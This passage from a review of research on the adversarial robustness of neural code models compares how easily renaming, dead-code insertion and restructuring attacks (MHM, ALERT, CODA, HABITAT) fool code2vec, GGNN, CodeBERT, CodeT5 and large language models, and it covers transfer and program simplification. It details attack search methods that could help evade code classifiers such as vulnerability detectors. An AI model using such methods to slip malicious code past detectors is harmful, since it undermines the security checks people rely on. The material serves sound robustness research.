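Yefet and colleagues offer three reasons why code2vec did so much worse than the graph models. It has fewer layers, its task has far more possible answers, and it has about 350 million trainable weights, compared with 1.6 million in GGNN and 11.5 million in GNN-FiLM. Because the models differ in all three ways, the experiment can't separate their effects. They also say comparing the models' robustness wasn't their aim.

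Rabin and colleagues removed most of these differences by having code2vec, code2seq and GGNN predict method names on the same Java code. They applied six fixed transformations, one place at a time, which produced about 2.8 million rewritten methods. They renamed variables to `var0` or something similar, without searching for names that would fool the model. The table gives the share of predictions that changed, averaged over the three datasets.

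| Transformation | code2vec | code2seq | GGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable | 44.9% | 48.5% | 33.4% |
| Invert a boolean variable | 49.2% | 49.0% | 32.5% |
| Swap `for` and `while` | 52.3% | 44.0% | 33.2% |
| Swap two independent statements | 65.4% | 43.3% | 29.0% |
| Turn `switch` into `if` | 38.4% | 32.8% | 44.8% |
| Add an unused string variable | 33.8% | 39.2% | 38.5% |

GGNN's prediction changed least often in four of the six rows. Rabin and colleagues attribute the other two results to how it passes messages. GGNN passes messages for a limited number of rounds, so those from an irrelevant statement may crowd out useful ones. Turning `switch` into `if` removes and inserts many nodes, which may disrupt a model that works node by node.

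These exceptions matter much less when only correct predictions are counted. The percentages include every changed prediction, even a change from one wrong name to another, and the models were wrong about 2.8 times as often as they were right. On the largest dataset, turning `switch` into `if` changed 45.5% of GGNN's predictions, but nearly all of those were wrong both before and after. Only 2.8% of its correct predictions became wrong, compared with 10.4% for code2vec and 9.2% for code2seq. Across all transformations and datasets, an average of 23% of code2vec's correct predictions became wrong, compared with 20% for code2seq and under 5% for GGNN.

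GGNN's correct predictions might have turned wrong less often just because they were on easier programs. It was right on 10% of those `switch` methods, perhaps only the obvious ones, while both path models were right on more than half. That explanation works less well on the smallest dataset, where GGNN was right on 16% of the programs used to test renaming and the path models on about 5% or less. Renaming made 4% of GGNN's correct predictions wrong, compared with 34% for code2vec and 31% for code2seq.

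The F1 scores suggest the opposite, but they are hard to interpret. When Rabin and colleagues added an unused variable to the methods in the largest dataset, GGNN's F1 fell from 55.2 to 36.1, a larger drop than either path model's. Yet the share of names it got exactly right stayed at 23.5%. Its wrong answers may have become much less like the right ones, or the two F1 scores may not be comparable. Code2seq's scores on the smallest dataset suggest a problem with the comparison, since the same change raised its F1 from 42.2 to 45.5 while its share of exact answers fell from 13.6% to 11.8%. The counts of correct answers that became wrong are easier to trust because they compare each program with its own rewritten version.

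Rabin and colleagues also had to write their own graph builder for GGNN. Their builder included seven of the original's ten edge types, so their result applies to this version of a single graph model.

### Sequences against trees

Zhang and colleagues compared a sequence model with a tree model by renaming identifiers. Each model had to tell which of 104 programming problems a program solved, using a dataset of about 50,000 C and C++ solutions. The sequence model was an LSTM, a recurrent network, that read the tokens in both directions. The tree model, ASTNN, cuts the syntax tree into one small tree per statement, turns each into a vector, and runs a recurrent network over those vectors in order.

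They attacked both models with MHM (Metropolis-Hastings Modifier), the random renaming search that Du and colleagues later included in their comparison. Let *p* be the probability the model gives the right answer before a proposed change and *p′* the probability after it. MHM accepts the change with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{1-p'}{1-p}\right)$$

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the ratio is 0.2/0.1 = 2, so MHM always accepts the change. If it rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the ratio is 0.5 and MHM accepts the change half the time. Accepting some unhelpful changes keeps the search from getting stuck on a name that no single change would improve.

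The MHM attack fooled the LSTM on 71.3% of 1,000 correctly classified programs and the tree-based ASTNN on 92.1%. ASTNN was more accurate on unaltered code (98.2% versus 92.9%), so higher accuracy didn't bring more robustness. After Zhang and colleagues added 2,000 adversarial programs to the training data, the attack's success rate fell to 46.4% on the LSTM and 54.7% on ASTNN, which was still easier to fool.

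ASTNN's tree structure may not explain this result. ASTNN had a vocabulary of 8,878 entries and the LSTM had 5,000, so the attacker had more names to choose from when attacking ASTNN. The LSTM also had much larger embeddings, with 512 dimensions compared with ASTNN's 128. Comparing models with equal vocabularies and similar sizes could give a different result.

*Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* repeats this task and adds clone detection and defect prediction. It introduces CARROT, a set of tools for attacking models, estimating their robustness and retraining them. For a model *C* and a program *x* with the right answer *y*, the true robustness *R*(*C* | *x*, *y*) is 1 if no sequence of allowed transformations changes the answer, and 0 if one does. The robustness on a dataset is the average over its programs. Nobody can check every sequence, so CARROT runs a collection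 of attacks *A* and records

$$\tilde R_A(C \mid x,y) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if an attack in } A \text{ finds an adversarial program} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A failed attack doesn't prove that a program is safe, so the average of these values is an upper bound on the true robustness. Adding attacks can only lower the bound. Suppose that, out of ten programs, renaming fools the model on six and dead code fools it on five, with three programs in common. Together the attacks fool it on eight, so the estimated robustness is 20%, while renaming alone would give 40%.

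CARROT's main attacks are gradient-guided renaming and a random search that inserts or deletes dead code, such as a loop that never runs. Under these attacks, its robustness estimates for ASTNN, the LSTM and the GRU (another recurrent network) were below 2% on both problem classification and defect prediction, but above 40% on clone detection. The task affected the results far more than the architecture did, and on two of the three tasks the attacks left almost no robustness to compare.

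The study suggests that ASTNN "might be more robust" than the two recurrent networks, but the evidence is weak. The suggestion is based on ASTNN's much higher estimate on clone detection, which is one of the cases in which CARROT's own search did badly. MHM reduced ASTNN's score on that task far more than CARROT did and, judging by the study's logs, CARROT's renaming often got stuck.

### The rankings side by side

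Models can differ more under weaker attacks, so the table uses the two random attacks from *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models*. For that paper, it shows the percentage of its original score that each model lost, averaged over tasks. CodeBERT was tested on two of the tasks, and CDLH, a tree network for clone detection, on one. For Ramakrishnan and colleagues, the table converts F1 scores on the small Java dataset into the percentage lost. Higher numbers mean a model was easier to fool, but they can only be compared within a row.

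| Study and measure | Sequences | Trees | Paths | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yefet and colleagues: correct predictions changed by renaming | | | code2vec 94% | GGNN 42%, GNN-FiLM 16% |
| Rabin and colleagues: correct predictions changed by fixed rewrites | | | code2vec 23%, code2seq 20% | GGNN under 5% |
| Ramakrishnan and colleagues: F1 lost, weaker attack | seq2seq 38% | | code2seq 41% | |
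| Ramakrishnan and colleagues: F1 lost, five combined changes | seq2seq 70% | | code2seq 63% | |
| Zhang and colleagues: correct predictions changed by MHM | LSTM 71% | ASTNN 92% | | |
| *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models*: score lost, random renaming | GRU 66%, LSTM 60%, LSCNN 52%, CodeBERT 62% | ASTNN 46%, TBCNN 65%, CDLH 64% | | |
| *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models*: score lost, random dead code | GRU 41%, LSTM 34%, LSCNN 45%, CodeBERT 25% | ASTNN 30%, TBCNN 13%, CDLH 27% | | |

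LSCNN is in the sequence column because it summarises each statement and then runs an LSTM over the summaries.

In both studies that compare paths with graphs, graph models were harder to fool. Rabin and colleagues' result is much stronger evidence than the other, because they used the same task and data for all three models.

Sequences and paths come out about even. Code2seq lost slightly more than seq2seq under the weaker attack and slightly less under the stronger one.

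The studies of trees and sequences contradict each other. ASTNN was easier to fool than the LSTM when Zhang and colleagues attacked them with MHM, but it lost less of its score than the LSTM under both random attacks in the later study. The later figures are averages over three tasks and measure lost score rather than attack success, so either difference could explain the reversal. Models of the same family also vary a lot. Under random renaming, the tree models lost between 46% and 65% of their scores and the sequence models between 52% and 66%, so we can predict little about a model's robustness from the fact that it takes trees as input.

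None of these studies tests graphs against sequences or trees under equal conditions. We also can't infer that graphs beat sequences from the findings that graphs beat paths and paths roughly match sequences, because the results for ASTNN show that the order can change across tasks and attacks.

### How far one edit spreads

Some families may be easier to fool because the same edit changes more of what their models compute. The `square` function from the start has only 18 tokens and nine leaves, so we can trace the effect of an edit by hand.

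A recurrent network reads one token at a time and computes each state from the current token and the state before it:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

In a recurrent network, changing a token alters the hidden state at that position and at every later one. If the network also reads backwards, the change can affect every position. The effect usually fades with distance because each new token partly overwrites the previous state, so the neighbouring states change most.

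A recursive tree network computes each inner node's vector from its children, so a changed leaf affects only its ancestors. Renaming `r` in `square` changes four of the six inner nodes (`Declare`, `Return`, `Body` and `Method`) and leaves `Parameter` and `Multiply` unchanged. ASTNN applies this recursion only within each statement, and its recurrent network then carries the change to other statements. In TBCNN, a changed leaf affects only the detectors that cover it, and their outputs matter only if they are large enough to survive the pooling.

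In a graph model, the effect of an edit spreads one edge further in each round. If messages can move both ways along an edge, the new name reaches every node in the `square` graph within five rounds, because no node is more than five edges from an `r`. Larger programs need more rounds, but data-flow edges provide shortcuts between distant uses of a variable.

Path models have no such chain of steps. A changed leaf immediately alters every path that starts or ends there. Take a method with 20 leaves, four of which are the same variable. There are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs of leaves, and each pair has one path. The 16 other leaves form 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs among themselves, so renaming the variable alters the remaining 70. That is 37% of the paths, though the variable makes up only 20% of the leaves. In general, for *n* leaves of which *m* change, the altered share is

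$$1 - \frac{(n-m)(n-m-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

When *m* is small compared with *n*, this is nearly 2*m*/*n*, twice the share of leaves changed, because a path has two ends and changing either one alters the path.

Adding code has a similar effect. If the attacker adds four leaves to the same method, there are 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 pairs, of which 86 (31%) are new. The original 190 paths remain but make up a smaller part of the input.

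This arithmetic illustrates a conjecture about why path models might be fragile and doesn't measure any real model. Code2vec and code2seq also leave out very long paths and sample the rest. If the sample is random, about 37% of the sampled paths should still change on average, but the share for any one program could be higher or lower.

### Does the spread predict the damage?

Some results fit this explanation. Rabin and colleagues renamed a growing share of the variables in methods that had at least four. On the smallest dataset, renaming a quarter of the variables changed 63% of code2vec's predictions and 54% of code2seq's. Renaming three quarters changed 75% and 71%, respectively. For GGNN, the figure stayed at about 30% throughout. Path models were also less sensitive to adding an unused variable than to renaming an existing one, as expected from the arithmetic.

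Some results from the same study don't fit this pattern. Swapping two statements changes no names and only reverses some of the paths between statements, yet it changed 65% of code2vec's predictions, more than any other rewrite. Rabin and colleagues think this is because code2vec learns a separate vector for each whole path, so it may treat a reversed path as entirely new. Code2seq builds each path's vector from its nodes and reads them in both directions, and swapping statements changed only 43% of its predictions. So two models that take the same paths as input can react quite differently to the same edit. Drawing a new random sample of paths may also have changed some predictions, regardless of the swap.

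If this account is right, long methods should also be harder to disturb, because renaming one variable usually changes a smaller share of a long method than of a short one. Rabin and colleagues found the opposite for both path models. The reason may be that long methods are harder to name correctly, since all three models changed their wrong answers more readily than their right ones.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues' results on single transformations are mixed. If spread determined how easily a model is fooled, code2seq's performance should drop more than seq2seq's whenever a name changes. With names chosen by gradient, it dropped more when they renamed a parameter, but less than half as much when they renamed a field or added dead code.

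A few paths can decide code2vec's answer if they get most of the weight, which a count of paths doesn't show. The declaration `int upperhexdigits;` adds two leaves, a type and a name. In the 20-leaf method, this would add 41 paths, for a total of 231, and only 21 of the new paths, or 9% of the total, would contain the new name. Yefet and colleagues still changed 78% of code2vec's correct predictions by adding one unused variable.

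The graph models are the clearest evidence against explaining vulnerability by how far an edit's effects can spread. GNN-FiLM passed messages for ten rounds and GGNN for six, so the effects of an edit could spread further through the graph in GNN-FiLM, but GNN-FiLM was harder to fool.

Whether a model uses names at all matters more than how far they spread. The 2022 study modified TBCNN to read the names at the leaves, and random renaming then reduced its score by 65%. A tree network that used only the grammatical type of each node would give the same answer after any renaming.

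## Are pre-trained transformers and large language models harder to fool?

The first attacks gave little evidence that pre-training on a large body of code makes a transformer depend less on variable names. In *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CodeBERT for three tasks and then searched for variable names that would change its correct answers. They succeeded on 53.62% of programs in vulnerability prediction, 27.79% in clone detection and 35.78% in authorship attribution, where the model picks the program's author.

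### Did data flow protect GraphCodeBERT?

The attack, ALERT, hides each piece of a variable's name and has a pre-trained model predict replacements. It generates 60 candidate names and keeps the 30 whose embeddings are closest to the original's. It then replaces the variables one at a time, starting with the most influential, and each time picks the name that most lowers the attacked model's confidence in the right answer. If this fails, ALERT runs a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of renamed programs, mixes and alters their variable names, and carries the most damaging programs into the next round.

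Yang and colleagues ran the same attack on GraphCodeBERT, whose input adds a graph showing which variable gets its value from which.

| Task | CodeBERT, clean accuracy | GraphCodeBERT, clean accuracy | CodeBERT, attack success | GraphCodeBERT, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability prediction | 63.76% | 63.65% | 53.62% | 76.95% |
| Clone detection | 96.97% | 97.36% | 27.79% | 7.96% |
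| Authorship attribution | 90.35% | 89.48% | 35.78% | 61.47% |

Renaming a variable doesn't change the edges of the data-flow graph, so the graph should make a model less sensitive to the new name. The result for clone detection fits this, but GraphCodeBERT was much easier to fool on the other two tasks.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the graph, because GraphCodeBERT's pre-training also drops one of CodeBERT's objectives, spotting replaced tokens. ALERT probably also tried different names on the two models, since it takes its candidates from the pre-trained version of the model it attacks. Vulnerability prediction is a poor test of robustness here. Both models were right only 64% of the time on a yes-or-no question, so many of their correct answers may have been close to guesses.

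It is also unclear how natural ALERT's programs look. Four programmers rated its renamings in 100 short C functions at about 4 out of 5 for naturalness on average, while GPT-4 rated ALERT's renamings below 2 in the study by Mu and colleagues. The programmers judged whether each new name looked natural and kept the original meaning. GPT-4 also judged how well the name described its role in the program. Because this is a stricter test and the two studies used different programs, the gap may not be a simple disagreement between people and a model.

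### Three models, five tasks and one attack

In *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models*, Tian, Chen and Jin (2023) fine-tuned CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 for five tasks each and attacked the resulting 15 models. On every task, the three models' clean accuracies were within three percentage points of each other, so this is a fairer comparison than most.

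The CODA attack borrows from programs that the model already labels differently. It finds the label that the model ranks second for the program under attack, samples training programs with that label, and keeps the 64 most similar ones. It rewrites the attacked program's loops, branches, arithmetic and constants to look more like those 64 programs, then renames its variables using names from them.

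In one example, CodeBERT recognised a sorting function with probability 96.52%. CODA then changed its `for` loops to `while` loops and renamed `a` and `n` to `t` and `len`, to match the loops and names in a function that checks for palindromes. After these changes, CodeBERT predicted `palindrome` with probability 90.88%.

| Task | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability prediction | 90% | 95% | 99% |
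| Clone detection | 45% | 27% | 42% |
| Authorship attribution | 79% | 92% | 97% |
| Functionality classification | 57% | 57% | unclear |
| Defect prediction | 95% | 97% | unclear |

The last two figures for CodeT5 probably contain a copying error, because the paper prints 78.07% for both and also repeats the results of two other attacks across those rows. The five printed figures average 78.9%, but the paper gives an average of 71.0%. If that average and one of the two 78.07% figures are correct, the other should be about 39%. The lower figure probably belongs to functionality classification, where the other two models were also much harder to fool than on defect prediction.

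GraphCodeBERT again did better than CodeBERT on clone detection and worse on authorship. But the authorship result depends on the attack. When Tian and colleagues used CARROT instead, it fooled CodeBERT on 44% of programs and GraphCodeBERT on only 32%.

They also ran CODA with only one kind of change at a time. These are the average success rates over the five tasks.

| Changes allowed | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 |
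|---|---|---|---|
| Restructuring only | 35% | 26% | 38% |
| Renaming only | 63% | 62% | 51% |
| Both | 73% | 74% | 71% |

Renaming harmed all three models more than restructuring did. GraphCodeBERT was the hardest to fool by restructuring, so data-flow input may help more against restructuring than against renaming. However, the averages don't show which tasks produced the difference, and one of the four restructuring rules also adds a variable.

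### A benchmark for renaming attacks

ALERT and CODA differ in both their candidate names and their search methods, so it's hard to tell which makes an attack succeed. To separate the two, *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combined seven search methods with three sources of names. It also compared ways to choose which variable to rename first. The attacks targeted CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on four tasks.

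One task was to identify which contest problem a program solves. Renaming `count` to `nil` in a short Java program was enough to make a model name the wrong problem.

The table gives the success rate of the best of the seven searches when using names close to the original. The figure in brackets is for an unguided baseline that tried random strings such as `IXSfZ`.

| Task | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 |
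|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | 55% (17%) | 76% (31%) | 77% (54%) |
| Clone detection | 25% (3%) | 23% (2%) | 8% (2%) |
| Authorship attribution | 39% (24%) | 66% (34%) | 77% (50%) |
| Problem classification | 56% (21%) | 49% (15%) | 72% (61%) |

CodeT5 was the easiest to fool on three tasks and by far the hardest on clone detection. Random strings alone fooled it 42% of the time on average, compared with 16% for CodeBERT, so an attacker can expose much of its weakness without a clever search.

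The choice of search algorithm can create or hide a gap in attack success between two models. On vulnerability detection, a greedy search succeeded 55% of the time on CodeBERT and 58% on GraphCodeBERT, while the genetic algorithm succeeded 41% and 76% of the time, respectively. ALERT relies partly on a genetic algorithm, so the large gap it found on the same task may be due as much to the search as to the models.

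Better searches also find more errors. ALERT, which combines greedy and genetic search, had an average success rate of 48% across all models and tasks. When Wen and colleagues replaced the greedy part with another method and chose names by their effect on the embedding of the whole program, the average rose to 61%.

With the genetic algorithm, attacks succeeded slightly more often on average when they used random strings as names (53%) than when they used names close to the original (49%). On clone detection, however, the closer names succeeded 17% of the time and the random strings only 6%. The closer names were also less conspicuous, as three developers flagged no more than 10% of them as unnatural, compared with at least 97% of the random ones.

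### Encoders, decoders and size

CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT are encoders, so each token can attend to the tokens before and after it. CodeGPT and StarCoder are decoders, in which each token can attend only to earlier ones. CodeT5 uses an encoder to process the input and a decoder to generate the output.

The evidence that adding a decoder makes a model easier to fool is mixed. The two renaming studies might suggest that it does, except on clone detection. In *A Small Leak Sinks All*, Li and Tang (2025) inserted dead code, comments and empty print statements instead of renaming anything. On authorship, they fooled CodeBERT, which has no decoder, 26% of the time and CodeT5, which has one, 23%. On the C functions that the other studies used for vulnerability detection, they fooled CodeBERT 10% of the time and CodeT5 41%.

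It is harder to tell how easily decoder-only models are fooled. Du and colleagues attacked CodeGPT, a decoder-only model, alongside CodeBERT and PLBART, an encoder-decoder model. In Mu and colleagues' naturalness ratings, ALERT's names scored about the same on all three models, between 1.65 and 1.69 for clone detection. So fooling CodeGPT didn't take noticeably stranger names, but these ratings are little evidence of how often the attack worked.

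The evidence on size is weaker still. *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a benchmark for program repair, reports that larger models often lost more performance than smaller ones when the code changed. Its example compares CodeT5-large with PLBART-base, which also differ in pre-training.

*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* includes several pairs of models from the same family, but the experiment that compares them most directly changed a program's inputs, not its code. Accuracy fell by 2.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 2.2 for the 14-billion one. For two distilled DeepSeek R1 models, it fell by 1.0 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 2.4 at 7 billion. The differences between sizes are small, and the larger model lost less accuracy in the first family but more in the second.

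None of these studies varies only a model's size, or only whether it has an encoder or a decoder, so we can't tell from them how either affects robustness. Asgari and colleagues also call for more tests of encoder-decoder and decoder-only models.

### What a random rewrite can tell us about a large language model

Most tests of large language models rewrite each program once, at random or by a fixed rule. They don't search for the version that most harms the model's performance, so their results aren't comparable with ALERT's or CODA's.

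Suppose a random rewrite makes 2% of a model's right answers wrong. If each new rewrite had an independent 2% chance of fooling the model on any program, an attacker with 100 tries would succeed on

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$$

of the programs. If the same 2% of programs failed every time and the others never did, 100 tries would still fool the model on only 2%. A single random rewrite can't distinguish these cases. On CodeBERT, Wen and colleagues' random baseline succeeded on 3% of clone-detection programs, while the best search reached 25%.

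As with code agents, some changed answers may only reflect variation between runs. *Consistent or Sensitive?* (2026), which covers automated code revision by models such as LLaMA-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, controls for this variation before attributing an effect to the rewrite.

### Predicting what a program returns

Output prediction is a useful test because the right answer depends only on what the program does, so a misleading name should not change the model's answer.

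*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (April 2026) tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 3 Pro and open models from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek R1, Nemotron and Llama 3.1 families on short Python functions from the CRUXEval benchmark. One set of rewrites of the functions swapped operands, blocks and loops or added dead code. Another replaced every identifier with a random one from popular Python projects, so the names were common but out of place.

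| Model | Original | Restructured or dead code | Renamed | Right answers lost to renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | about 76% | about 76% | at least 23% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% | at least 1% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 67.8% | 61.7% | 61.3% | at least 10% |

The last column divides the drop in accuracy by the original accuracy, which makes it closer to an attack success rate. The actual success rate is at least this high, because renaming may also have turned some wrong answers right. Accuracy changed little for most of the other models.

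So two models that started with the same accuracy reacted very differently. However, GPT-5.2's drop may not be specific to equivalent programs, because its accuracy fell nearly as much, from 99.1% to 79.6%, when only the function's input changed. GPT-5.2 may have seen the benchmark's questions during training and done worse on anything unfamiliar. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better on the new inputs than on the old ones. The experiment used the default settings for both models, so GPT-5.2's result might change if it were set to reason for a different length of time.

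*CodeCrash* (Lam, 2025) tested 17 earlier models in April 2025 on 1,279 questions about a program's input or output. Its strongest structural test, as *TREAT* (2025) describes it, combines renaming, reformatted expressions and garbage code. This test lowered the models' scores by more than 14 percentage points on average. Misleading text, such as comments that contradict the code, lowered them by more than 11 points. Comments don't affect what a program does, so a model misled by one fails on an equivalent program in which no name or statement has changed.

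A model that reasons step by step could trace the code and ignore the names. Reasoning does raise accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B got 37% of the original CRUXEval questions right, while a version trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning got 68%, though that version still lost more than six percentage points when the code changed. In CodeCrash, reasoning models used two to three times as many tokens, and wrong hints about the expected output led QwQ-32B to write more than 12,000 unnecessary tokens. So reasoning seems to help models understand programs without making them immune to misleading ones.

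### Misleading names in other tasks

A random name takes information away from the model, while a misleading name also supplies false information. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* by replacing names with similar ones, with placeholders such as `var0`, or with names from an unrelated program.

The test appeared in September 2026 but used older large models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, LLaMA3-70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2). The tasks were matching code with descriptions, code search, summarisation and completion. Performance generally fell as the names in the code became less informative and then misleading. The answers also moved towards what the borrowed names suggested, so the models weren't just failing on unfamiliar input.

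In these tasks, unlike output prediction, names are often good evidence. A person summarising a function would reasonably use its variable names, and Shen and colleagues don't argue that a model should ignore them. They also tested type inference on examples where the surrounding code was enough to determine a variable's type. Names had a smaller effect there, which suggests that the models rely on names less when the code itself makes the answer easy to find.

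*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) cites a 2024 study with a similar result for code search and clone detection, where misleading names often did more harm than random ones.

Program repair showed a much larger effect. In *HEJ-Robust*, from May 2026, renaming local variables reduced the share of bugs that a model could fix within ten attempts by 50.5% to 57.3%. Renaming parameters, with new names from the same procedure, did much less harm, and swapping loops fell in between. The models tested include the older CodeT5 and PLBART, so these losses may not carry over to current systems. The code agents that Mahmud and colleagues tested lost at most 6.7 points on average.

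None of these tests measures whether a large language model can find vulnerabilities in rewritten code. This gap is serious because vulnerability detection was among the tasks where the fine-tuned models were easiest to fool, and people who write malicious code have a reason to try. The newest model in the output-prediction tests, GPT-5.2, came out in December 2025, so the results don't show how later models would do.

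### Do adversarial programs transfer?

Hiding a model's gradients and limiting how often people can query it gives a company little protection if adversarial programs made for an open model also fool the company's model.

Wen and colleagues measured how often adversarial programs that fooled one of CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 also fooled another. Programs made with MHM, the random renaming search, transferred most often, at about 33%. But MHM found fewer adversarial programs than the other methods. For every method, roughly 15% of all the programs that the first model had classified correctly were turned into adversarial programs that fooled both models.

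They also tried the programs on GPT-3.5, through ChatGPT. For each attack and source model, they used a very small sample of ten adversarial programs from the authorship task. The best attack had an average transfer rate of 42%. However, ChatGPT's task was different from that of the source models, which had to pick an author from a list. The example prompt gives ChatGPT two pieces of code and asks whether the same person wrote them, so answering "no" after a renaming isn't clearly a mistake.

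Li and Tang's study, from November 2025, went from older models to three larger ones: CodeLlama-7B, StarCoder and StarCoder2-3B. Their attack, HABITAT, picks the places in a program where a change would most affect the source model's representation. At each place, it chooses among six kinds of insertion, such as a block under `if False` or an unused variable. To decide which insertion to try next, it gives each one, *a*, the score

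$$Q(a) + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N(a)}}$$

where *Q*(*a*) is how well the insertion has worked so far, *N*(*a*) is how often HABITAT has tried it, *t* is the total number of tries and *α* sets the weight on exploring. With *α* = 1 and 20 tries in total, an insertion with a value of 0.5 after ten tries scores 1.27, and one with a value of 0.4 after two tries scores 2.13. HABITAT would try the second one, because it knows less about it.

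Each cell of the table gives two transfer rates, the first for the authorship programs and the second for the C functions from the vulnerability data.

| Source model | CodeLlama-7B | StarCoder | StarCoder2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 17%, 58% | 9%, 6% | 16%, 23% |
| CodeT5 | 42%, 56% | 10%, 9% | 7%, 26% |
| UniXcoder | 28%, 65% | 7%, 3% | 8%, 16% |

These figures come from a test in which the larger models were given the original and altered programs together and had to classify them as functionally equivalent or not. An attack counted as successful if the model answered "not equivalent". Because the models weren't identifying authors or detecting vulnerabilities, the figures don't measure transfer in the usual sense. Judging by the published scores, every pair in the test was equivalent, so a model that always answered "equivalent" would look perfectly robust. StarCoder's low rates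 may partly reflect a bias toward that answer.

The authorship rates for CodeBERT's programs correspond to 16, 9 and 15 out of 95. Those 95 probably include many failed attacks, and most may not have fooled even CodeBERT, the source model, because HABITAT fooled it on only about a third of the authorship programs at best.

Li and Tang infer that code models share a weakness because pre-training teaches them similar properties of code. Their best evidence is that two insertions, the `if False` block and a `while False` loop, worked on all three source models. They also found that CodeT5's internal vectors were much closer to CodeLlama's than CodeBERT's were, and argue that similar models share more vulnerabilities. The authorship results fit this argument, since adversarial programs built using CodeT5 fooled CodeLlama more often than those built using CodeBERT, but on the C functions the two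 sets were nearly equal. The distance between vectors is also hard to interpret, because the same position in the vectors of two separately trained networks need not represent the same thing.

Other results from the study suggest that the weaknesses are partly specific to each model. For most pairs of models, the correlation between the places where a change mattered most was below 0.1. On the C functions, Li and Tang also let HABITAT reuse its record of what had worked on two of the source models when it attacked the third. This changed its success rate by less than one point, whichever model it attacked.

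## What do the models rely on that an equivalent program can change?

A successful attack shows that a model's answer depends on something an equivalent program can change, but not what the answer was based on before the attack. To find that out, researchers have deleted code from programs, looked at the model's attention and neurons, and tested what information its internal vectors contain.

### Deleting code until the answer changes

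*Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification* (Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour, 2021) uses delta debugging, a method programmers use to cut a crashing input down to the part that causes the crash. Their tool, SIVAND, cuts a program down to a part for which the model still makes the same prediction. It needs only the model's output, so it works on any architecture.

SIVAND starts by splitting the program into two parts. It runs the model on each part alone, then on the program with each part removed in turn. If the model makes the same prediction on one of these smaller programs, SIVAND continues with that one. If not, it splits the program more finely. It stops when deleting any single token would change the prediction.

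Suppose a program has eight tokens and the prediction needs only tokens 3 and 6.

| Current program | Split into | Deletion that keeps the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 | 2 parts | none |
| 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 | 4 parts | 1 2 |
| 3 4 5 6 7 8 | 3 parts | 7 8 |
| 3 4 5 6 | 2 parts | none |
| 3 4 5 6 | 4 parts | 4 |
| 3 5 6 | 3 parts | 5 |
| 3 6 | 2 parts | none, so the search ends |

In one real example, code2vec had to predict the name of this Android method from its body, and correctly answered `onCreate`.

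```java
public void onCreate(Bundle savedInstanceState) {
    super.onCreate(savedInstanceState);
    setContentView(R.layout.fragmentdetails);
}
```

By deleting characters instead of whole tokens, SIVAND reduced the method to `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}`. Code2vec still predicted `onCreate`, with a probability of 79%. The probability was still 98% after SIVAND had cut most of `Bundle` and `setContentView`, the names from which an Android programmer might recognise the method. The model seems to have relied on the call to another method of the same name.

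The main test covered two models that name methods and two that detect variable misuse. The table shows how much of each program SIVAND could delete, on average, when the model's original prediction was correct.

| Model | Task | Tokens deleted |
|---|---|---|
| code2vec | Method naming | 62% |
| code2seq | Method naming | 61% |
| Recurrent network | Variable misuse | 94% |
| Transformer | Variable misuse | 89% |

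The gap between the tasks comes partly from the test's rules. The naming models accept only code that parses, so SIVAND had to keep some brackets and keywords. For variable misuse, it had to keep every variable, and the percentages cover only the other tokens.

Most of the models stayed confident until the last deletion, so one or two tokens could separate a confident right answer from a wrong one. Wrong answers needed no more code than right ones, since SIVAND could delete about 65% of a program when the model was wrong and 63% when it was right.

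The two misuse models sometimes relied on different clues to the same bug. One Python function passed `mtime` to a call that should have received `name`. The recurrent network needed mainly the code around that call, while the transformer needed a later line that assigns a value to `mtime`, which is odd for a variable the function has already used. Both clues are reasonable, so a short explanation isn't necessarily a bad one. Rabin and colleagues were more troubled that the models' predictions didn't seem to depend on whether the rest of the function made sense.

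### What deletion leaves out

A reduced program contains one set of clues that is enough for the prediction, but there may be others. When SIVAND reduced a method called `main` by deleting whole syntax-tree nodes, it left only a header with the parameter `String args`. When it deleted characters instead, it left a call to something named `Main`. Either clue was enough for code2vec, so an attacker who removed one might not change the prediction.

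Rabin and colleagues infer that models which rely on so few features must be highly vulnerable to changes in them. The survey by Yang and colleagues calls this reliance the fundamental explanation for adversarial programs. It explains some of them, because if a prediction depends on a variable's name, renaming the variable removes the clue. But an attacker can't freely rename `onCreate` in the example above, because Android calls the method by that name.

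Deletion tests also can't show what happens when an attacker adds code. In Yefet and colleagues' experiment, adding an unused variable changed most of code2vec's correct predictions, even though it left every original token in place, including the few that had been enough for the prediction. So a few tokens are enough only if nothing else in the program points more strongly to another answer.

It's also unclear how far the results apply to ordinary code, since a fragment like `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}` is unlike anything in the training data. The test is slow to run on a large scale. *Diet Code Is Healthy* (2022), which offers a faster way to shorten programs, estimates that SIVAND needs hundreds of hours for 10,000 functions.

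### Detecting a bug that is no longer there

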